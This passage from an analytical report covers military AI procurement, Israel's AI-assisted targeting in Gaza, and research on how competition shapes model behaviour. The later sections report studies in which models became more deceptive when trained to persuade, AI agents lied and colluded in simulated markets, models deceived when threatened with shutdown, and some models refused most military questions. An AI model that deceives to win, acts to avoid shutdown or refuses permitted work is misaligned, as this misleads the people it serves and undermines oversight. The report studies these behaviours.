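This clearly crosses OpenAI's red line, but the published contract may not prevent it. If the weapon has passed its tests and senior reviews, the Pentagon could say that the commander exercised enough judgment by choosing the area and the time. No other rule would then require human control over each attack, so the weapons clause would not apply. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. That would stop the Pentagon from installing the model on each drone, but here the drones only follow orders from a server. The Pentagon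 might avoid this design anyway, since an enemy could jam the connection. If it used the design, only OpenAI's safety software could stop the attack, and only if the company really is free to refuse a lawful use.

### Google signs in April

Google signed its own classified agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It allows the Pentagon to use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", but also states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

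Alex Turner, the former DeepMind employee who had tried to stop the deal, argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the words "should not" are not binding. He adds that even if they were, they would allow the surveillance as long as someone supervised it appropriately. Fortune (2026) quotes Turner as saying that Google also accepts that it cannot veto any use and commits to changing its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI says it retains control of its filters.

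Google told Bloomberg that it provides access through an API, so the customer sends requests to the model without receiving a copy. Managers gave staff the same reassurance. Turner thinks this reassurance is misleading because classified networks have no connection to Google's data centres. He guesses that Google's servers sit inside the military's network, where Google cannot see the requests.

More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, they argued that the only way Google could be sure of avoiding inhumane uses was to "reject any classified workloads". This demand was very broad and would also have excluded classified cyber defence. Turner signed the letter despite thinking it drew the line in the wrong place. About 250 staff had signed an earlier petition asking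 Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, to oppose a deal.

Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, both resigned. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported Mayrhofer's departure in June. Dean left by August, but no public evidence shows that the deal was the reason. In October the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's current military contracts, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left the same month. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese summary of a BBC report, quotes his view that Google appears to have no power to control how the Pentagon uses its AI and to know little about that use. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and usage policy.

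Staff opposition had some effect before the signing. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had given up Project Maven after the protests of 2018. They became more worried when Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Protest could delay a deal by making Google look unreliable, but the Pentagon could still get AI from OpenAI and xAI, which had already signed.

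Google kept some ability to refuse particular projects. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, it withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. But Google could review that project because the contest had a stated purpose. Under an agreement for any lawful use, it may never learn that someone has used Gemini for something similar.

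### The other suppliers

On 1 May, in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Pentagon named eight companies that would deploy AI on its classified networks.

| Supplier | Use allowed | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | The clauses above and its own safety software |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Wording on surveillance and weapons that Turner considers non-binding; no veto |
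| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Lawful operational use | None published |
| NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection | Lawful operational use | None published |

Not all of these companies could replace Claude. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are large cloud computing providers. Warren pointed out that Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. Microsoft had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Like OpenAI, it defended a competitor's right to refuse the Pentagon's terms while agreeing to supply the Pentagon.

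Outsiders know little about whether the terms have since changed. In July Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as in February, and whether the Pentagon had denied Anthropic any language that it offered to another supplier. OpenAI has published only one revision to its limits, that of 2 March. In September an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. Either the unpublished text is stronger than the published extracts, or he was describing the contract generously. The xAI and Google documents released to The Intercept have no oversight section, but this is weak evidence because the government had not yet handed over the companies' contracts for classified work.

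### How a willing supplier weakens a refusal

A supplier's refusal puts pressure on a buyer only to the extent that the next-best available product is worse. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon, OpenAI's model 90 and xAI's Grok 70, and the Pentagon values freedom from Anthropic's two limits at 20. If only Anthropic refuses to drop the limits, the Pentagon switches to OpenAI, because it loses 10 from using a worse model but gains 20 from avoiding the limits. If OpenAI refuses too, switching to Grok would mean losing 30 to gain 20, so the Pentagon would do better to accept the limits, even though xAI is willing to supply it without them.

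The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a refusal can matter even if another supplier will sign: the other supplier may not be as good. OpenAI's decision still mattered despite xAI's willingness, as long as the Pentagon thought Grok was a poorer substitute.

The Pentagon arranged substitutes early. Warren cites a report of xAI's agreement dated 23 February, the day before Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. But replacing Claude took much longer than signing a contract. In early March neither xAI's nor OpenAI's models were ready for classified networks, according to Mowshowitz. In May Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that Claude was widely regarded across the government as better than its competitors and that military users were slow to give it up. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026)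 reported that the Pentagon did not approve an OpenAI product even for unclassified work until 31 August, after months of security testing. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the Pentagon difficulty for about half a year, until the other models were in place and, by Michael's account, had caught up.

Warren quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would "push Anthropic to drop its reservations". Publicly, the Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. That is a sensible aim whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits, and the same contracts could serve both purposes.

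Competition probably influenced Google more clearly than OpenAI. Turner says senior managers assured him throughout March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. It signed in April, after two competitors had. Google defended the agreement by saying it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and technology companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). But Google had also seen the government punish Anthropic, and Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include the clause by July. Fear of the government could therefore explain Google's change of position just as well as fear of competitors.

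OpenAI gained business from Anthropic's exclusion, but it had not publicly refused these terms before. It says it had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready, and that the armed forces need strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI. These explanations may be sincere. OpenAI took an opportunity Anthropic had lost, but the timing does not show that it would have insisted on stricter terms without that competition.

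### If every supplier had refused

If the companies had refused together, the Pentagon would have had three main choices: accept the two limits, use weaker models or try to compel the companies. It could have run open models such as Llama, whose licence already allowed military use by US agencies. It could also have invoked the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had threatened to do. Designating every leading developer a supply-chain risk would have been much harder, because that would have excluded the best AI from the Pentagon's own systems.

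There is some evidence that the Pentagon would have compromised. By Mowshowitz's account, it refused to give up analysing bulk data on Americans in its talks with Anthropic, but days later it agreed with OpenAI on language that appears to restrict that. Axios reported that the OpenAI agreement had seemed at risk unless the two sides addressed surveillance, so the Pentagon may have given way to avoid losing a second supplier. It may also have trusted OpenAI more, or seen the loopholes that Carson described.

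Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms he proposed for Google and would still have had xAI as a supplier. But he thinks Google could have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown its independence earlier. On the invented figures above, that coalition would have been enough. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic and OpenAI did not even compare terms, because OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it.

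A successful coalition would also have strengthened the Pentagon's main objection. An elected government can buy from another company when one refuses a lawful use, but if every capable developer refuses, a few executives have in effect decided what the armed forces may do, and voters can reverse that decision only through a law compelling the companies to sell.

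## Israeli targeting in Gaza and Microsoft's cloud

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google negotiated with the Pentagon over contract terms on human control. For such rules to work, the people who use an AI system also have to follow them in their daily work. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli army bombed Gaza with the help of AI systems that recommended targets. Intelligence officers later said they had approved many recommendations almost automatically, although the army says its rules require an analyst to check each one. Israeli intelligence also relied on Microsoft, which in September 2025 disabled some of the services it provided because of reports of mass surveillance.

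### From a score to an air strike

The army's two best-known targeting systems are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which lists buildings that the army believes militants use, and Lavender, which lists people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, described how the second system worked. Its sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to choose targets.

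By their account, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the system then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book suggests features that could raise a person's score, such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

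Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. An officer checked the recommendation, and someone added the person to a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted a targeting officer when the person entered the family home. Officers then checked whether the number of civilians likely to die was within the limit their commanders had set. If it was, the air force could bomb the house. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save more expensive guided bombs, and the unguided bombs often destroyed the whole building.

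People could have stopped the process at several of these steps, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon as the Pentagon defines one.

### The officers' account and the army's reply

| Subject | Officers' account | Army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | Up to 37,000 suspected militants, most of them junior | There is no such kill list |
| Human review | Often about 20 seconds, to check that the target was a man | An analyst must independently verify each target |
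| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders | Officers assess each attack individually and do not carry it out if the expected harm is excessive |

The officers also said that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and concluded that 90% were connected to Hamas. The army then told officers to treat Lavender's recommendations much like orders. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly.

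The real number could be higher. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a militant, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified. Officers also lowered the threshold on some days, and a sample taken at one threshold cannot measure the errors at a lower one.

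The figure of 37,000 is the number of people Lavender marked at its peak, not the number the army attacked. The officers spoke of thousands of deaths, but there is no public count of deaths from strikes that began with Lavender.

The officers' accounts also differ. One said the limit on civilian deaths started at 15, fell to five after a week and then rose again, while another remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army approved the wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war and expanded the list of targets after that. They may have been describing different periods, but the differences make it hard to estimate how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

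Even the lowest of these limits was loose compared with those in the US air war against Islamic State. Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run that campaign, said in 2021 that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. When the target was a low-level commander, he said, the limit was typically zero.

### What outsiders could check

Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' claims. The Guardian published similar testimony, but its articles are not independent confirmation because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper.

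The Israeli army has confirmed that the Gospel and Lavender exist. It promoted the Gospel in November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly, and its spokesman defended the use of Lavender in April 2024, as UPI (2024) reported. But the army disputes accounts of what Lavender does. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the army's description of Lavender as "simply a database". In a statement carried by Dawn, the army denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

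That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He described a system that learned the features of known militants, ranked other people by how closely they resembled those militants, and helped find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' description of the technology, but it does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the results during the war.

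Casualty figures also fit their claim that the army bombed many people at home. Abraham cites UN data showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, belonged to just 1,340 families. The data do not show which of those homes the army chose because of Lavender.

Later assessments have mostly been critical. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. UN special rapporteurs condemned the use of both systems, according to the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Such legal judgments depend heavily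 on whether the reported facts are right. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

### How the checks got shorter

The army's written rule and the officers' account could both be accurate, because the rule, as the army describes it, requires an independent examination but sets no minimum time for one. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarises Guardian interviews, reports that before the war several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign it off. An officer who listened to a voice for 20 seconds to make sure it was male could also say he had checked the target.

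The number of targets made longer checks impractical. One officer could review 37,000 people in about five working weeks at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 18 years at an hour each. An army that wants that many targets within weeks must find far more analysts or shorten the checks.

+972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’* reports that in earlier wars the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets, after ten days of fighting in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. In 2019 the army created a targets division to find more of them with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had once found as few as 50 new targets in Gaza in a year, and that the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the army attacked 15,000 targets, about ten times as many as in the whole 2021 operation.

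Once software could find targets this quickly, the people who approved them became the slowest part of the process, and they were under pressure to approve more. One officer told Abraham that superiors "really shouted at us" for more targets. A member of the targets division told +972 Magazine that staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Commanders could count targets at the end of every day, but they had no comparable measure of care, because they learned of a mistake only if someone found out who had been in the house.

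Officers checked Lavender's recommendations carefully at first, but stopped doing so after finding that the system was usually right. If nine out of ten recommendations are correct, an officer who examines them closely will spend most of the day confirming them. But the short check that remained, which tested for a male voice, could not catch a common mistake. According to one officer, Lavender often marked the wrong person because a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

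Demand for targets also influenced who counted as one. On days with too few targets, officers lowered Lavender's threshold, and it then marked more police officers and civil defence workers. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. Officers could do all this without changing the army's written rule on verification.

Some of the officers defended the system. One trusted it more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said there was no time in a war to investigate every junior militant. The army claims that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). People choosing targets in anger may make more mistakes than software does, but testing these claims would require error rates for human analysts working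 without AI, and the army has not published any.

A more accurate Lavender would have prevented only some of the harm. People chose to attack junior militants at home, use unguided bombs and accept the deaths of 15 or more civilians in each strike. Those choices would have killed families even if every man Lavender marked had been a militant. AI made it practical to apply those choices to tens of thousands of people. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI also made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

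### What Microsoft found

According to The National (2026), The Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to collect and analyse the content of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli defence ministry once. In May, after interviewing dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

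After the Guardian report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had found evidence for "elements" of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, announced that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services used by one unit of the ministry.

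The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, rather than the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not look at their content in such investigations. Such records can show that a customer stores an enormous amount of data without showing what the data contains. A report carried by SecurityWeek went further than Smith did, saying the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Microsoft's published findings also do not connect the stored calls to Lavender or to any air strike.

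Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft therefore enforced its limit on surveillance only after people outside the company revealed what was happening. Its first review of the same customer had found no violation, probably because the company did not yet have such precise allegations to investigate.

Some Microsoft staff may have known more than headquarters did about the ministry's use of Azure. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an investigation into whether local managers had been open about that use. Several managers in the office's governance department had also left.

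In June Microsoft published its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company said its factual findings had not changed and promised, among other steps, stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that Microsoft would also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. These employees may learn things about a customer that they are not allowed to tell their managers.

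The Decoder (2026) pointed out that the final report omits the departures in Israel. The campaign group Access Now complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

### Why Microsoft could act, and where its customer could go

Microsoft could switch off the disabled services because it ran them on its own computers. Meta has no such control over a copy of Llama, and Anthropic could not shut down the models it had delivered to the Pentagon. Microsoft's contract also helped, because its usual terms applied under what it called a "standard commercial relationship" with the ministry.

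Amazon and Google may have less freedom than Microsoft to cancel their contracts. In 2021 they beat Microsoft to win Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract. Globes wrote that they are believed to have accepted protections that make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally, and that both companies let the government collect data more freely. This is industry opinion, not published contract language. The digital rights group EFF asked both companies how they were keeping their human rights promises and received no substantive answer.

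Microsoft also had reasons other than its principles to act. Employees had protested for months, and some protesters had broken into Smith's office in August. Because the data were in the Netherlands, Microsoft risked legal trouble in Europe. Israel had less power over Microsoft than the US government had over Anthropic. Israel could take its own business elsewhere, but it could not order American defence contractors to stop using Azure.

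Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian report, before Microsoft disabled anything. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the calls to Amazon Web Services, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the army nor Amazon commented, and it is not publicly known whether the transfer went ahead.

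By May 2026, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to estimates reported by Globes. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. In August, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reported that government bodies were still moving to the two Nimbus suppliers.

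Microsoft enforced its own limit, but there is no evidence that the surveillance stopped. The customer had alternatives, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic's refusal. Moving a huge archive takes time and money, and losing Azure's AI services may have hampered the unit for a while. A larger effect would have required Amazon and Google to enforce a similar rule.

Competition may also have made the original problem harder to detect. Globes reported an industry view that Microsoft had appointed Haimovich partly to win more government business despite losing Nimbus. A local office with that task has a reason not to ask a large customer awkward questions. But secrecy rules or loyalty to the army could also have kept staff from asking, and Microsoft has not published what its investigators concluded about them.

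### Wartime urgency and rivalry between states

The evidence supports wartime urgency as the main reason for the shorter checks. All six officers said the attack of 7 October had strongly influenced the army's rules on bombing and civilian deaths. They described grief, anger and "hysteria" among professional staff, and two of them spoke of revenge. The timing also fits this explanation, because the army approved the wide use of Lavender about two weeks after the attack. The officers did not say that the army had to keep up with another country's AI, and Hamas was not competing with Israel to build targeting software.

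Fear of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon may even have reduced the bombing. One officer said the army stopped attacking junior militants mainly to save munitions in case one broke out. Others said American pressure was part of the reason.

The army set up its targets division four years before the war and was already using AI to find targets in 2021, so wartime urgency does not explain why the systems existed. The army wanted to avoid running out of targets in its next conflict with an armed group, which is a kind of military competition but not a race between states.

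A race between states could still produce similar pressure in peacetime. Under Hegseth's January memo, for example, American reviewers might face the same demand for quick approvals without having been attacked. But they would have time to test their review process before a war, which the Israeli officers lacked. An army can add known errors to a list of recommendations and measure how many its reviewers catch in 20 seconds.

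## Whether competition changes how models themselves behave

In the earlier cases, people changed what customers could do with a model but left the model itself mostly unchanged. Competition could also change the model, because a developer may train it to do whatever wins customers, or build a version for a buyer who wants fewer refusals. Several experiments show that training a model to win people over can make it less honest. It is less clear that competition is the cause, and there is much less evidence about military models.

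### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two drafts for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities, who each picked a favourite. El and Zou trained the model on the draft most of them preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each draft. El and Zou always instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

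The trained models won slightly more often than the originals. The largest gain was Qwen's on social media, where it won about 57.5% of the comparisons. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for several kinds of misconduct in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before training and after the second version of the training.

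| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

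Nine of the ten rates rose. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

The abstract makes these changes sound larger than they are because it gives relative increases. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also combines results from different training runs. Its 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained with the first method, but its 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with the second. With the first method, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

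More deception did not always bring more wins, either. With the first method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15 in 1,024, but its win rate hardly changed. The increase looks more like a side effect of the training than a trade of honesty for wins.

El and Zou checked their results against human judgments. People who compared Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56%), close to the gain with simulated customers. Human reviewers mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, although GPT-4o missed some encouragement of unsafe behaviour. But the test for disinformation was crude, because it counted any number that did not appear in the source as disinformation, even a correct one.

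The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, whose members El and Zou described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again in every case, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The most important gap is that El and Zou trained every model on a contest. They had no comparison group trained on, say, audience scores for each message by itself. Even the contest was between two drafts by the same model. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding a model for popularity can make it less honest, but it cannot show that having a rival makes this worse.

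### Whether it takes a rival

A later experiment suggests that no rival is needed. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the prosecutor moved that estimate. No model argued for the defence.

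With a juror who started out sceptical, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six afterwards. Because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, Wei and colleagues could identify inventions more reliably than El and Zou could. The models also made things up in conversations about selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which they had not trained on. Some of the inventions were probably errors rather than deceit, because the models became worse at recognising them as training went on, even when Wei and colleagues asked about them outside the trial.

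Honest tactics such as logical argument also worked on the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. Wei and colleagues tried telling the models which tactics were off limits, but the benefit faded as training continued. Penalising those tactics reduced their use by more than half, but it also reduced the gain in persuasiveness to about 27%, compared with roughly 75% for the smaller model trained without a penalty.

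Competition could matter here because a company that applies the penalty gets a less persuasive model than a competitor that does not. Wei and colleagues measured this trade-off, which Armstrong and colleagues assumed in their model of a race. The measurement does not show whether companies respond by dropping the penalty.

Other researchers have given models actual competitors. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending machine businesses. The agents used 13 advanced models. Their instructions were to make a profit and included nothing about deception. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude.

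About two-thirds of these emails made false claims, many of them about payments or deliveries. Of the 218 misaligned emails that had a summary of the agent's reasoning, only 33 had a summary that confirmed a dishonest intention, and most of those 33 involved collusion. The agents may have made some of the false claims because they lost track of transactions. Proposals to collude made up about a fifth of the misaligned emails. They are odd evidence that competition is harmful, because an agent that offers to fix prices is trying to avoid competing.

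An agent was more likely to send a competitor a misaligned email after receiving one from that competitor, much as human players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race copied their rival's last move. Li and colleagues found no clear link between misaligned emails and falling revenue, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Every agent had competitors, so this study has no comparison group either.

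*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. Six models bid for contracts, then revised their strategies after seeing the results. The models refined their lies and often won more. But at least 84% of their single-round bids had contained a falsehood before any revision, even when the instructions did not mention deception, so that rate had little room to rise.

Two studies are more informative because they vary the kind of pressure. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares AI sellers facing higher platform fees, a debt crisis or a price war. When buyers could rely only on sellers' reputations, deception was about the same under all three. Adding a warranty scheme almost eliminated deception under higher fees and debt, but was much less effective in a price war. This is some of the best evidence that competition in particular can weaken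 a safeguard, although the market was simulated.

*Lying to Win* (2026), by contrast, found that telling three models they were playing to win or lose did not make them deceive in a guessing game. When the instructions threatened them with shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in about 27% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 42%. Merely describing a task as a contest may therefore have little effect on a model that has not been trained to compete.

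### Models made for governments

Developers also change models for particular buyers. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that they could operate in top-secret environments. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says that the company built them in response to feedback from government customers, that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and that they went through the same safety testing as its other models.

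Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean weaker values. A commercial model might refuse to summarise a secret report on a foreign missile for an analyst with the right clearance, because it has learned to be wary of leaked documents. Answering would help the analyst and break none of Anthropic's rules. A model that also became willing to plan the mass surveillance of Americans would be a different case, because Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon still forbade that. Anthropic's statement concerns classified material and includes no figures for other requests.

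The statement is good evidence that a buyer's needs affected the model's training, but it does not show that competition did. Anthropic would have had reason to fix unhelpful refusals even if it had been the government's only supplier.

Other large developers have revealed less about how their government models behave. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed version of OpenAI's contract was a request rather than a measurement. Google's safety filters are software around the model, so they can be changed without changing the model itself. Outsiders would need refusal rates for the government versions to check OpenAI's claim that its competitors have reduced their safeguards.

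### How often models refuse military questions

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in 31 public models using 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The veterans chose realistic, common questions that they thought a model might treat as unsafe. A program searched the answers for signs of refusal, and another model classified each as a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

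| Model | Answered | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The remaining responses were mostly evasions or, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, blanks that probably came from separate filtering software.

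The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures don't estimate how often a soldier would meet a refusal. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if its competitors' models look unhelpful. However, the company also published unflattering results for its own products. EdgeRunner 20B is an OpenAI open model that the company adapted for military use. It refused 96.7% of the questions, almost exactly as many as the original, so teaching a model about military subjects evidently does not make it willing to discuss them.

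*ARMOR 2025* (2026) reports very different results on another set of military questions, with no model refusing more than 1.7% of them. The few refusals tended to be on serious subjects, such as when troops may open fire and how they should treat detainees. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of these questions but 25.8% of the veterans' questions. GPT-5 Mini answered about 94% of the *ARMOR 2025* questions correctly but refused about 95% of the veterans'. Refusal rates are therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the questions were.

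The rates also do not match the companies' positions on military work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about eleven times as many of the veterans' questions as GPT-5.2 did, although Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted them. A company can train a cautious public model while promising the armed forces broad freedom, or the reverse. Researchers would need to test successive government models from the same company to find out whether competition for defence contracts reduces refusals.

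### Models as leaders of rival states

Refusing to answer a question is different from showing restraint in a crisis. Researchers have studied restraint by putting models in charge of imaginary states. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. In another study that year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

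Payne's own simulation was longer and more elaborate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, and each model played one of those games against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side knew.

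The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. The models never used any of the eight options to make concessions, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position.

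GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. It rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with one. This seems relevant to a race, in which each side fears it will soon be too late. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios that also differed in other ways, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of those differences.

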